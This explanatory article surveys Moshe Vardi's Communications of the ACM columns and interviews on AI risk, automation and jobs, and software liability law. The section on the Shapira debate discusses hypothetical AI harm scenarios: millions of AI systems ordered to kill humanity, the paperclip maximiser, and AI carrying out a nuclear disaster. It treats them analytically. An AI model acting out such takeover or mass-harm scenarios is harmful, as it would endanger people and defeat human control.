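# Moshe Vardi's Communications of the ACM columns on AI, jobs and the responsibility of computing

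## Who is Moshe Vardi, and how dangerous does Vardi think AI is?

Moshe Y. Vardi is an Israeli logician and computer scientist at Rice University. From 2008 to 2017 he edited Communications of the ACM (Communications), the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. He still writes a column there, and for more than a decade he has used it to argue that artificial intelligence threatens jobs and the social order more than it threatens human survival. He also argues that the pursuit of profit steers the technology badly, and that law and the computing profession must correct this.

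His own research is on automated reasoning, the attempt to make machines draw logical conclusions. With Pierre Wolper he devised a simpler method of model checking, in which software checks whether a design behaves as specified in every possible run. In an interview for the IEEE Computer Society's *Finding the Beauty in Computer Science and Engineering* (2025), Vardi recalled that a conference rejected their paper on the method in 1985 because it looked too simple. The two added a complicated section, and another conference accepted the paper in 1986. Nobody reads that section now. Vardi and Wolper shared the Gödel Prize in 2000. Vardi also spent years at Intel helping turn the theory into a language its engineers could use.

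In the early 2000s, American computer scientists feared that Indian firms would soon write all the world's software, and ACM's chief executive, John White, asked Vardi to help lead a study. The study, published in 2006, was reassuring. White then asked him to take over Communications of the ACM, Vardi said in the magazine's *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*. The job included writing editorials, which made him start thinking about computing and society, he told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, a 2026 episode of Doom Debates.

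Each column is one signed page of opinion that gives Vardi's views, not ACM's, though his long editorship gives it more prominence than other opinion pieces. One page leaves little room for data or objections. Vardi writes partly to find out what he thinks, which is also why he refuses to write with generative AI. Readers do respond, and in March 2012 the magazine printed a letter from Robert Thibadeau, who had known Steve Jobs, flatly contradicting Vardi's remark that Jobs was not an engineer.

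### Joy's question and the problem of hype

Vardi dates his worry about AI to 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz Jeopardy. For years before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, computer scientists had expected a machine to win. Watson's win was a surprise, he explained in Vardi and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi* (2024). It made him suspect that AI was closer than people thought, and he has been "somewhat of a Cassandra" since.

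Vardi's first AI column, "Artificial Intelligence: Past and Future", appeared in January 2012. According to the summary in Communications of the ACM, it opened with the Kasparov match and the cool reaction of John McCarthy, who had coined the field's name. Vardi also repeated a question from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, about whether the future needs us. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a Wired article of April 2000, Joy had warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Vardi discussed Joy again in an October 2012 essay for The Atlantic. In the passage that Nextgov ran as *The consequences of machine intelligence* (2012), he contrasted Joy, "a very mainstream technologist", with the futurists who expected to be immortal by 2045, and observed that Joy's warning had made little impact.

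Robert Schaefer, a reader, did not think the question urgent. In *From Syntax to Semantics For AI*, a letter the magazine printed that March, he argued that AI would not replace human reasoning soon because programs only follow rules, and somebody still has to choose the problem, write the rules and decide what counts as a solution. Vardi's own version of Joy's question has become less about survival and more about what people are for if machines can do everything people do. He has also complained that hardly anyone in the field asks what happens if it succeeds. After one talk on automation and labour, a listener advised him to stop giving such talks because they would be bad for funding.

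Vardi has also repeatedly complained about hype. His slides for a 2023 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Past and Present*, covered the field's earlier booms. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a simple neural network to grow into a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build computers for logical reasoning. Both efforts disappointed, and an "AI winter", a long slump in the field, followed each. Yet he began the lecture with a riddle, asking when a lily that doubles in size every day and covers a pond in thirty days would cover half of it. The answer is day twenty-nine, so someone watching such growth sees very little until just before the end.

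Vardi gave his bluntest warning about hype in Vienna, at a workshop that IWM's *Quo Vadis Informatik* (2024) dates to 28 and 29 November 2024. "We are at peak hype" about AI and machine learning, he wrote in his slides for *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?*. He was attacking the fairly specific idea that learning from data had overthrown the older computer science of models and logic. He called the change a "paradigm glide" instead. Machine learning can recognise a stop sign, but rules determine whether to stop, and a safe car needs both. As evidence of limits, he cited press reports that the leading laboratories were gaining less from ever larger models, and a study in which changing the names in mathematics problems could alter results by 10%. Those findings concerned the models of autumn 2024 and are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Even then, Vardi wrote in the slides that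 progress in machine learning was revolutionary.

In the talk, Vardi held to the view he had published four months earlier. In "Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?", in the July 2024 issue of Communications of the ACM, he recalled that AI had "overpromised and underdelivered" for decades. After ChatGPT arrived, he wrote, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, "does not seem so far off". One reader replied that AI was still overpromising and that Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, had fooled people just as easily. Vardi had already conceded to Steffen that two years earlier he would not have guessed that machines would produce fluent text so soon. He regards the brain as a biological machine and would not bet against people building its equal. He said nobody knows whether such a machine would wait for instructions or develop motives of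 its own, and he wanted the industry to slow down for that reason.

### "Screwed", but not doomed

Shapira, who puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 50%, asked Vardi for his P(doom), his estimated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Vardi answered that the concept is not well defined. He said there are many possible dooms, and giving a single probability seemed to him to treat the outcome as fixed when people can still change it.

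He instead offered a calculation that does not involve AI. It assumes that the economy grows by 2.1% a year for a thousand years, which he described as roughly the rate since the Industrial Revolution, while the population rises from about ten billion to a hundred billion. Output per person would then be "in the billions" of dollars. He concluded that a finite planet cannot support a hundred billion people who spend like billionaires, so humanity must find an equilibrium with nature or it is doomed.

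Vardi's calculation points in the right direction but understates the result by a factor of roughly a thousand. At 2.1% annual growth, the economy doubles about every 33 years, or thirty times in a millennium, and grows by a factor of 1.021 to the power of 1,000, which is about 1.06 billion. World output today is somewhat above $100 trillion a year. Multiplying that by 1.06 billion and dividing it among a hundred billion people gives each about a trillion dollars a year. The correction only strengthens his case that growth at this rate has to stop. It does not follow that people die when growth stops, and Vardi acknowledged this when he said, "We might get wiser."

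Shapira got around the problem of definition by defining the outcome as everybody dead, with no descendants, by 2050. Vardi agreed to "less than one percent" after being pressed three times, and added that such numbers come out of thin air.

That low figure comes from Vardi's confidence in people and has little to do with doubt about the machines. We would have to be "incredible idiots", he said, to let the technology get so far out of control that it wiped us out. He told Shapira he could think of nothing humans do that a machine could not do in principle. He would bet money against human-level AI by 2030, but not against it by 2050. For the 2030 bet, he cited the views of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Judea Pearl that language models lack a model of the world or a grasp of causes. These dates are loose, since he called 2050 about fifteen years off when it is nearer twenty-five.

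Vardi is less confident about how people will live with AI. He put the chance that we are "screwed" at fifty percent. By that he means mass unemployment and the political resentment it breeds, young people who never learn to think hard because they always have a crutch, and virtual friends who make no demands. He finds a life without difficulty meaningless, and says that nobody climbs Kilimanjaro to be carried up by a robot. Oddly, he objects that "doom" is too vague to have a probability, but gives one to "screwed", which is much vaguer and has no date attached.

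### Millions of geniuses in a data centre

Shapira's main objection was a thought experiment based on a phrase borrowed from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "a country of geniuses in a data center". In it, millions of AI systems, each as able as a human genius, work together. Shapira asked whether humans or the machines would win if someone with full control of the machines ordered them to kill all humans.

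Vardi gave several answers, beginning with inequality. He said the Industrial Revolution led to two communist revolutions that killed, by his figure, about a hundred million people, and that angry people might burn down the data centres. He then turned to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips. Vardi said such beings already exist in the form of large corporations, which maximise profit instead of paperclips and which society has not found a way to restrain. Shapira said this was worth worrying about but was not what he had asked.

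Vardi's third reply addressed the question more directly. He said that AI so far has no agency, in the sense of beliefs, desires and intentions of its own. An AI agent books flights because a person told it to. This argument addresses the fear that a machine will come to hate people on its own, but not Shapira's case, where a human supplies the goal. It doesn't address Bostrom's case either, as Vardi recognized when he pointed out that somebody had built the paperclip machine to make paperclips.

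Vardi changed his mind during the debate. He said he had always pictured doom as AI deciding to destroy humanity, but the history of nuclear weapons suggested that things could simply get out of hand. In the scenario he described, tension rises between China and the United States, AI controls the nuclear forces, and something humans do sets off a disaster that AI carries out.

The new route did not raise his estimate, because he thinks people can guard against it. Treaties and safeguards, such as the rule that two people must act together to launch a missile, have so far prevented nuclear war. When Shapira asked whether the data centre's chance of success would be very low, Vardi said no. He replied that "we will not necessarily build such a data center", or would at least not let a passing janitor type the fatal command. He comes close to conceding that such a machine could succeed and that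 safety depends entirely on prevention.

Prevention is also the weak point of the argument. States hold nuclear weapons and guard them closely, whereas private companies build AI. Vardi often complains, and did again minutes later, that in the United States they do so with no regulation and no liability. So he is counting on safeguards that, by his own account, society has not yet put in place. He may be right that it will, since a scare can push people to act, but then his estimate of under one percent is mostly a forecast about politics, and he otherwise describes himself as a pessimist about politics.

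### Why sign a statement about extinction?

In 2023 Vardi signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Shapira raised it in the last minutes of the episode, Vardi replied that signing does not mean agreeing with every line. He said he wanted society to have some control over a technology whose direction was set by the drive for profit, and that extinction was "not necessarily" the main issue.

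Vardi could consistently sign such a statement while putting the risk below one percent. A half-percent chance of losing everyone amounts to some forty million expected deaths, which is plainly worth a government's attention. But shortly before the question came up, Vardi had closed off this defence by comparing extinction with the drive from Houston to Austin. He would make the drive for a $10,000 fee, although he guessed that it carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, but at one percent he would stay at home. People "just ignore" one-in-a-million risks, he said, and he did not think the risk of extinction was "in the one percent". A risk stops being negligible somewhere between those two figures, which differ ten-thousandfold, and he never said where extinction falls. The comparison is also shaky because the driver collects the fee and takes most of the risk, whereas everybody shares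 the risk of extinction and a few companies collect the profits.

Vardi's signature fits his views only as support for regulation. His excuse about not agreeing with every line is weak because the statement is a single sentence about extinction. Shapira suggested that for Vardi it might as well have been about the risk of getting screwed, and Vardi replied, "For example." His signature shouldn't be counted when measuring how many experts fear extinction.

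### A bubble and a revolution

On 4 October 2026, Vardi told Avi Blizovsky (2026), of the Hebrew science site Hayadan, that he feared a nearer danger, an investment bubble. He said companies were spending heavily on AI infrastructure without showing a business that would pay for it, and he thought a crash could do serious economic damage. He added that he is no expert on business and relies partly on the financial press. He also predicted that AI would have a much bigger effect than the internet.

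He reconciles the two with Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. The dot-com crash ruined many investors around 2000, but the internet still went on to change commerce and daily life. The parallel shows that a bubble and a revolution can go together, but it gives no date for either, and Amara's law is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts. Vardi admitted to Blizovsky that his own forecasts about which jobs would go first had come true in the wrong order. He would not describe life ten years from now, because people are the part that is hard to predict.

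## What did Vardi predict about AI and jobs, and what happened?

Vardi's first public forecast about jobs, in the offshoring study, was reassuring. In 2004, when consulting firms were predicting that millions of American software jobs would move abroad, ACM set up its Job Migration Task Force, chaired by Vardi and Frank Mayadas. The task force included labour economists, social scientists and computer scientists. They studied the software work that developing countries do for export and its effects on companies, research, security and education.

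William Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi published the findings in February 2006 in *Globalization and Offshoring of Software*. They estimated that offshoring eliminated about 2 to 3 percent of American IT jobs a year. Without new jobs, losses at that rate would shrink the workforce by 18 to 26 percent in ten years. But ordinary turnover creates and destroys far more than 2 to 3 percent of jobs each year, and the United States already had more IT jobs than at the height of the dot-com boom. "The notion that information technology jobs are disappearing is just nonsense," Vardi told the New York Times, in a remark the Computing Research Association reprinted in *ACM Job Study* (2006).

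Norm Matloff disagreed in a newsletter headed *self-serving study reaches preordained conclusions* (2006), arguing that ACM had an agenda and that anyone could have guessed the result. Ron Hira, who studied offshoring at the Rochester Institute of Technology, found it strange that the task force was optimistic despite admitting it had no good data, according to Computerwoche's *Career watch*. Both criticisms were reasonable. ACM was hardly neutral, since its president, David Patterson, openly worried that gloomy talk was driving students away from computing.

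Later evidence mostly supported the task force. A 2008 survey that Computerworld covered implied that offshoring displaced 1 to 2 percent of IT workers a year, slightly less than the task force had estimated. Looking back after four years in *Globalization and Offshoring of Software Revisited*, Vardi found no evidence of a measurable effect on total IT employment in rich countries. He accepted that many people had lost their jobs, and he replied "Good for whom?" when people asked whether offshoring was good or bad.

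In 2006, Aspray and his co-editors also advised students to choose occupations that were unlikely to move to a low-wage country or be automated. Automation was an afterthought then, but six years later it was Vardi's main worry.

### If machines can do the work

Vardi set out the argument in the Atlantic essay that Nextgov excerpted in October 2012. He began with Alan Turing's 1950 argument that nothing rules out an intelligent machine. Progress had been slower than Turing hoped but had never stopped, so Vardi expected that by 2045 machines could do a very large share of human work, if not all of it. Earlier machines competed with human muscle, and people could move to jobs that needed a brain, but robots would have both muscle and brains. Vardi asked what people will do if robots can do almost any work that people can.

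Vardi leaves a gap in this argument when he moves, without much comment, from what machines can do to what employers will use them for. Employers' decisions depend on prices, laws and what customers want, as well as on engineering.

He also thought technology was already eliminating jobs, and called productivity growth from technology "at least a major factor" in the job losses of the Great Recession. That claim looks weaker now, because American unemployment fell from around 8 percent when he wrote to just under 5 percent by early 2016, even though computers improved a great deal in that time. An ordinary slump and a slow recovery explain that pattern better than automation does.

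### The shrinking middle

In his February 2015 column in Communications of the ACM, Vardi was more specific about the damage, asking whether information technology was destroying the middle class. He was replying to David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, who had told central bankers at their 2014 meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that journalists exaggerate how far machines replace people. Autor relied on what he called Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, a skilled driver cannot write down everything that driving involves, so a programmer cannot turn it into rules.

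Vardi accepted much of this but pointed to another of Autor's findings, labour polarization, in which well-paid and badly paid work both grow while the work between them shrinks. Computers are good at routine tasks, which fill a lot of middle-wage jobs in offices and factories. They also make professionals and managers more productive, which raises the value of their work. Computers make little difference to badly paid work. At a conference in New York in June 2016, which Communications of the ACM covered, Vardi explained that a machine that cleared restaurant tables would need dexterity and an awareness of its surroundings. That would make it very expensive, while a busboy earns the minimum wage.

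Vardi wrote in the column that middle-income jobs, such as those in sales and office work, had once made up most American jobs, but that their share had been shrinking for twenty years. The same pattern appeared in Autor's data for 16 European Union countries. From 1979 to 2007, wages rose consistently in professional, technical and managerial work but stagnated in middle-income jobs, and the loss of middle-income jobs also pushed down pay at the bottom. Vardi usually gave manufacturing as his example. He said in New York that American factories were producing more than ever, but that their productivity had doubled in twenty years and they needed about half the workers.

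People tend to remember only the gloomier of the column's two forecasts. Vardi thought a major displacement of human labour was unlikely within about ten years. Over fifty years, he thought it risky to bet against machines that learn from examples what nobody can write down as rules. He wrote, "My own bet is on disruption rather than on equilibrium and adjustment."

### Fifty percent unemployment

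Vardi reached a much larger audience in February 2016, when he spoke in Washington at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. According to Rice University's announcement of the talk, *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), he expected machines to be capable of almost any human job within 30 years. The figure that made the news, more than 50 percent unemployment, appeared there in a question about whether the global economy could adapt to it. Zillman (2016) covered the session in Fortune under the headline *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work*. GeekWire's report was closer to Vardi's point that half of the world's people may have no job within 30 years.

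Vardi's "half" referred to labour-force participation, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one. The official unemployment rate counts only jobless people who are looking for work, and a rate of 50 percent would be about twice the worst of the Great Depression. GeekWire gave the American participation rate as 62.4 percent, so more than a third of people were already outside the labour force. A drop to half would be a fall of about 12 percentage points over thirty years, which would be serious but far from the end of work.

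Vardi prefers the labor force participation rate to the official unemployment rate because the latter omits people who have given up looking for work. That complaint is fair, but participation also falls when more people study or retire, so an ageing population lowers it regardless of automation.

Vardi still tells the story of a Guardian reporter at the meeting who asked him whether emotional work would remain human. He told Shapira that he answered, "Would you bet against sex robots?" Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, later took the opposite side in his book *Robot-Proof*, which treated empathy as a human speciality. Vardi now says that virtual companions have proved him right, since they can at least fake empathy. They have shown that people will accept fake empathy from a companion, but not whether nurses and teachers will lose work to it.

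### Lives saved and jobs lost

Driving was the job Vardi wrote about most. His May 2016 editorial in Communications of the ACM, "The Moral Imperative of Artificial Intelligence", began with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had acquired something like intuition by playing against itself, without anyone having to put the skill into words. Vardi saw this as a way around Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can explain. In 2004 economists had used the paradox to argue that driving would not be automated in the near future, but a year later a Stanford vehicle drove itself over 100 miles of unrehearsed desert trail. Vardi expected engineers to solve the remaining technical problems with automated driving within a decade.

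Car accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year worldwide, and human error causes over 90 percent of the accidents, so Vardi reasoned that automated driving could save more than a million lives a year. But close to 10 percent of American jobs involve operating a vehicle, and he expected most of them to disappear. In New York he estimated the loss at about ten million jobs, four million of them held by professional drivers. These workers typically have a high-school education at best, and he thought they were more likely to move down to worse-paid jobs than up to better ones.

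Vardi concluded that saving lives must come first, so there is a moral imperative to develop and deploy the technology. He said the answer to the labour problem would be "not technical, but sociopolitical". He doesn't explain why, but presumably it is because a driverless car harms a driver only if the driver needs a wage to live on, and a government can change that without keeping dangerous cars on the road. In an interview after the Washington meeting, published in The Huffington Post as *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Millions Of Lives -- But There’s A Catch*, he suggested considering a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. He also thought computing professionals had a duty to admit the harm and to work on it with social scientists.

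Vardi's estimates of the lives saved and the jobs lost through automated driving are both high. Saving a million lives a year would require automating nearly all the world's driving with machines that make no fatal mistakes. Ten million lost jobs must include many people who drive only as part of their work, such as plumbers, who would still be needed if their vans drove themselves. He also compares deaths worldwide with jobs in the United States. About 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015, so the comparison within the United States is perhaps 30,000 lives saved a year against up to ten million jobs lost. Vardi is probably still right to rank the lives above the jobs, because the deaths recur every year and people can recover from losing a job.

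The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton had found that death rates among middle-aged white Americans were rising because of suicide and substance abuse. In the same editorial, Vardi suggested that the disappearance of millions of jobs might explain the rise. If he is right, driverless cars could cause deaths through unemployment as well as prevent them on the road. The case for deploying the cars then depends on having a sociopolitical remedy ready when drivers lose their jobs, but Vardi treats that as a separate problem for later.

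### Weavers and horses

Some replies to Vardi were just mockery. A writer for Techdirt (2013) introduced the 2045 forecast with jokes about terminator-like robots. The serious objection came from economists. Ben Miller and Robert Atkinson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, put it forcefully in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?* (2013), which answered the general claim rather than Vardi in particular.

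Miller and Atkinson accused the pessimists of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that there is only so much work to be done. They argued that when a machine makes a product cheaper, somebody spends the savings, which creates work elsewhere. Because human wants are close to infinite, this process need not end. They added that fears of machines taking jobs return whenever unemployment is high, as they did in the 1930s and again in 1961, when President Kennedy called full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge of the decade. By 1966 unemployment was very low, and a national commission concluded that technology did not threaten employment.

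Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong* quotes the economist James Bessen's favourite example, weaving. During the nineteenth century, machines removed 98 percent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that the number of textile jobs quadrupled. If hours stayed similar, four times as many workers each making fifty times as much cloth would have raised output about two-hundredfold.

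One of Vardi's answers appeared in *Are robots going to steal your job?* (2016), a Guardian article in which he compared automation to heating a pan of water, which gets hotter until it suddenly boils. The comparison explains why a good record so far proves little, but it doesn't show whether automation has a boiling point or how near it is.

Vardi offered some evidence for this in *Humans, machines, and the future of work* (2016), where he quoted the economist Kenneth Rogoff's version of the objection. He noted that only 0.5 percent of American workers in 2010 had jobs in industries that had not existed in 2000, and that Facebook employed fewer than 13,000 people. But counting jobs in new industries misses new jobs in old industries, where much new work appears, such as data analysis in hospitals. A reader of the article also asked how much of the stagnation in wages was due to weaker trade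 unions and foreign competition, whose effects Vardi had not separated from those of machines.

His best reply is a story about two horses around 1900 discussing the motor car, in which one assures the other that new technology always creates new jobs. Employment for horses peaked in 1915, and most horses in the Western world are now pets. The parallel isn't exact, because horses don't vote or own shares, but it shows why weavers kept their jobs: the last 2 percent of the labour still needed a person. If machines had done all of it, more demand for cloth wouldn't have employed anyone. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether, and when, machines will take the last 2 percent. Miller and Atkinson mention robots of the 22nd century in passing, while Vardi says it will happen by 2045.

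He also doubts that society could adjust fast enough. He estimates that society took at least 200 years to adapt fully to the Industrial Revolution, ending with the welfare states built after the Second World War, and that it may have only a few decades this time.

### Is a life of leisure bleak?

People often told Vardi that if machines did all the work, everyone could enjoy their free time. John Maynard Keynes had imagined in 1930 that a century later most people would work 15 hours a week. Vardi replied in the Atlantic essay that machines might not leave people even 15 hours of work, and that the economy would need rebuilding to support billions of people at leisure. He also wrote that he didn't want such a life, because "work is essential to human well-being".

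He developed the last point through a reading of Genesis in *The Future of Work*, a 2015 essay in Communications of the ACM. Adam and Eve had plenty of food in the garden and nothing to do, and Vardi thought them no better off than apes. After they were expelled and forced to work, human beings mastered fire and invented farming. The wish to escape toil has driven much of human progress, and he wondered what would drive it once the toil was gone. He left open whether people can have a flourishing life, which the Greeks called eudaimonia, without work.

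With Shapira, Vardi was less tentative and called the prospect bleak. He said that men of prime working age who have no job very often play video games, while women without paid jobs usually look after someone. This evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. Men who are out of work in a society that expects them to have a job often lack money and status too, so they may be a poor guide to a society where nobody needs a job. The women in his example suggest that people can find useful things to do without an employer. Vardi has shown that people need to be needed, but they can meet that need without paid work.

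### The wrong order

The best evidence so far on what AI has done to jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson. Vardi cited his 2011 book with Andrew McAfee, *Race Against the Machine*, in the Atlantic essay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

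The 19 percent is a gap between two groups of young people, not the share of exposed jobs that have vanished. Fortune (2026) recalled that critics attacked the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in 2025, even though the team had tried to allow for other economic shocks. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the gap has kept widening since then, which makes it harder to dismiss as a temporary slump in hiring. Vardi discussed the disappearance of junior programming jobs in his July 2026 column. Bessen remains unworried about programmers, and in Slashdot's *The Case Against an Imminent Software Developer Apocalypse* (2026) he predicts that a large amount of new software will keep developers in work. This is the same argument as the one about weavers, and it may well hold for developers as a group while beginners struggle to find jobs.

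Judging by the overall numbers, Vardi's cautious 2015 forecast was right, since the next ten years brought no major displacement of workers. The official American unemployment rate stayed between 4 and 5 percent throughout 2025. Labor force participation, the measure he prefers, was between 62 and 63 percent, about the same as when he spoke in Washington. His forecast for 2045 has nineteen years left, but participation barely fell toward 50 percent in the first ten.

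Vardi's prediction about driving has held up less well. The decade he allowed for solving the technical problems ended this year. Driverless taxis now operate commercially, and Waymo, the largest American operator, was already giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in spring 2025. But that is still a tiny share of American driving, and nothing close to the loss of ten million jobs has followed.

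Vardi told Blizovsky in October 2026 that he had expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last. But the move to driverless cars has been slower than he expected, and doctoral students in mathematical and theoretical fields are asking him what place they will have. He tells them to be flexible and nimble, though he didn't say that their work would disappear.

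Vardi could have foreseen from his own remarks about busboys that driving would be hard to automate. Driving also takes constant awareness of the surroundings, and the machine that replaces a driver is expensive. He had also told The Huffington Post that rewriting each state's traffic and liability laws would be slow and agonizing. Software that drafts a proof or a program avoids these obstacles because it needs no new vehicle, its mistakes seldom kill anyone, and a copy costs almost nothing. In 2015 Vardi, like most labour economists, had considered high-skill work safe from automation because it needed "cognitive skills that computers cannot match".

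## Whom does Vardi hold responsible for computing's harms, and what remedy do the columns propose?

In 2019 Vardi blamed computing's harms on weak laws. By 2025 he also blamed the people who work for technology companies. He has wanted regulation throughout, but he now puts much more emphasis on individual conscience.

### "A public policy crisis"

In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected data from millions of Facebook profiles without consent and used it for political purposes. The Boston Globe declared that computer science faced an ethics crisis, and universities hurried to add ethics courses. In his January 2019 column, *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, Vardi doubted both that there was an ethics crisis and that ethics courses were the remedy.

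Vardi compared computing with the Ford Model T, which went into production in 1908. Cars still kill more than a million people a year, but the fatality rate has been falling for a century because of safer cars and roads, driving licences and drink-driving laws, not ethics training for drivers. He thought the same applied to surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting people's data and making money from it through targeted advertising. The problem, he wrote, was that it is "completely legal in many countries", and it is unreasonable to expect a company to give up a legal and profitable business. He thought it misguided to criticise such business models as "unethical". He answered the industry's complaint that regulation chills innovation by saying that the whole purpose of regulation is to chill certain kinds of innovation.

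The Model T example shows that law can work, but it explains little about how laws get passed. Outrage preceded the main American car-safety law, which Congress passed in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused manufacturers of putting style and cost ahead of lives. Vardi partly concedes the role of outrage when he says that countries ban the trade in human organs because people find it repugnant. His own appeal for regulation had no such anger behind it, and in 2023 he recalled that it had met "a collective shrug".

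Robert Atkinson, who is more optimistic about automation than Vardi, draws the opposite lesson from cars. In ITIF's *Beware of Tech Principles in Sheep's Clothing* (2022), he asks why AI should differ from cars and vacuum cleaners, whose makers had to act responsibly or lose customers. Cars are an odd example, since the law required much of their safety. Market pressure also works best when the buyer is the person at risk, but an advertising business sells to advertisers rather than to its users.

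At least one company has apparently turned down legal profits. After theodp (2022), in *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, posted a later Vardi column on Slashdot, a forum popular with programmers, a reader described working for a maker of surveillance cameras. Its managers learned from a trial that a government agency had misused their best equipment, so they dropped the agency as a customer and then left the business altogether. Three-quarters of the staff lost their jobs, and the company folded in the credit crunch of 2008. The story is anonymous, and tight credit finally closed the firm, but the losses help explain why few managers would follow its example.

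### Who pays for a software flaw?

Vardi made his most specific case for regulation in "Accountability and Liability in Computing", in the November 2022 issue of Communications of the ACM. After 75 years of computers, he wrote, the field still doesn't know how to build secure systems. He blamed a market failure. Security costs money and slows software down, and the companies that could provide it don't bear the cost of leaving it out. Their licences disclaim liability for any damage, and users accept those terms by clicking "I agree".

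Suppose, for example, that a vendor with a million customers could fix a flaw in its product for $2 million. There is a 20 percent chance that criminals will exploit the flaw, which would cost each customer $50, or $50 million in all. The expected loss is $10 million, so the flaw is well worth fixing. But the licence leaves that loss with the customers. If an attack would cost the vendor only $5 million in lost sales, its own expected loss is $1 million, and it saves money by doing nothing. If the vendor were also liable for its customers' losses, its expected loss would rise to $11 million and it would pay for the repair. Even if it passed on the whole cost, each customer would pay $2 to avoid an expected loss of $10.

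Vardi wants strict liability, which means that the vendor pays even if it was not careless. Many readers objected. In the discussion under Slashdot's *Is There a Lack of Market Incentives for Cybersecurity?*, one with 15 years in the security industry called large penalties naive because nobody has proved they can build perfectly secure software. But strict liability doesn't require perfect software. If the chance of an attack in the example were 2 percent, the vendor would sensibly leave the flaw unfixed and compensate its customers if an attack came. That case also illustrates the better point in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, which is that a cost falling on outsiders does not by itself prove that the market has failed, because sometimes the repair isn't worth the money.

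But licences explain only part of what goes wrong. Another reader brought up Equifax, the credit-reporting company that exposed financial data on more than a hundred million people in 2017. Most of them were not its customers and had never agreed to anything. Equifax later settled for up to $700 million, or less than five dollars a person. American product-liability law normally covers injuries and damaged property but seldom purely financial loss, so removing the waivers would not help many victims. They would need a new law. Vardi asks for one, but he doesn't say which losses it should cover.

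In *Security Costs Money. Who Pays?* (2017), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, raises another difficulty. The vendor may no longer exist by the time somebody finds the flaw. Vardi considers only making vendors pay, which Bellovin says they can do even years later. Bellovin adds that an insurance scheme or taxpayers can pay instead, and that otherwise society suffers the failures themselves.

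Readers also feared that liability would kill open-source software, whose authors often give it away. Lawmakers can address this with an exemption. A directive that the European Union adopted in 2024 extends strict liability to software sold from 9 December 2026 and forbids vendors to waive it by contract, but exempts free software supplied outside a business. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, which goes some way towards what Vardi wanted, but it leaves out most of the financial harm from a data breach. In the United States, vendors can still waive liability by contract. In *Cybersecurity's Original Sin*, a 2026 post, vtrandy, a retiring security chief at Virginia Tech, writes that nine of the ten most common security mistakes on a 2001 list remain largely unsolved, and that licences protecting vendors are one of the main reasons.

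### Abolishing "I agree"

A year later, in a column that the Baker Institute also published as *To Regulate Tech, Nullify Click-Through Contracts*, Vardi proposed a law to nullify all click-through licences. Microsoft's ran to more than 15,000 words in 2020, and according to the New York Times an average person would need 76 working days to read a year's worth of privacy policies. Courts sometimes strike out the worst terms of an adhesion contract, which is one the weaker party cannot negotiate, but Vardi thought that was too little. He could buy a car with a cashier's cheque and a signature on the title forms, so he saw no reason why a laptop should need a long agreement.

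Vardi also argued, in reply to believers in free markets, that a market without government is an illusion because governments define property and enforce contracts. In his view, a government that enforces contracts may also decide which contracts deserve enforcement.

International Policy Digest's *The Hidden Traps of 'I Agree'* describes a New Jersey couple whom an Uber driver gravely injured in a crash. An appeals court held that they could not sue the company because their daughter had accepted the terms of Uber's food-delivery app, which required private arbitration of disputes. The law Vardi proposes would have let them go to court.

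The proposal would do less for privacy than he suggests. The United States has no general privacy law, so companies could often keep collecting data without a contract. The comparison with a car also works better for a laptop than for an email account, where somebody has to decide what users may send and when the provider may close the account. Vardi wants elected legislatures to write those rules, which is reasonable but would give them a lot of work. Hoffman (2023), in *Defeating the Empire of Forms*, observes that legal scholars have usually proposed careful repairs because modern commerce can hardly function without standard forms. He adds that hundreds of such proposals have failed to stop the forms from spreading, which is a point in favour of a blunter remedy.

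Vardi and Brett Frischmann, a law professor, have since worked out a replacement for one-click contracts. They would still abolish these contracts, but would let companies use software that teaches customers the important terms and records evidence that they understood. Jotwell, a journal in which law professors recommend each other's work, praised the idea of replacing the customer's duty to read with a duty on the company to teach. The process would be slower, partly by design, because a company that has to teach every clause has a reason to write fewer of them.

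### Responsible machines or responsible people

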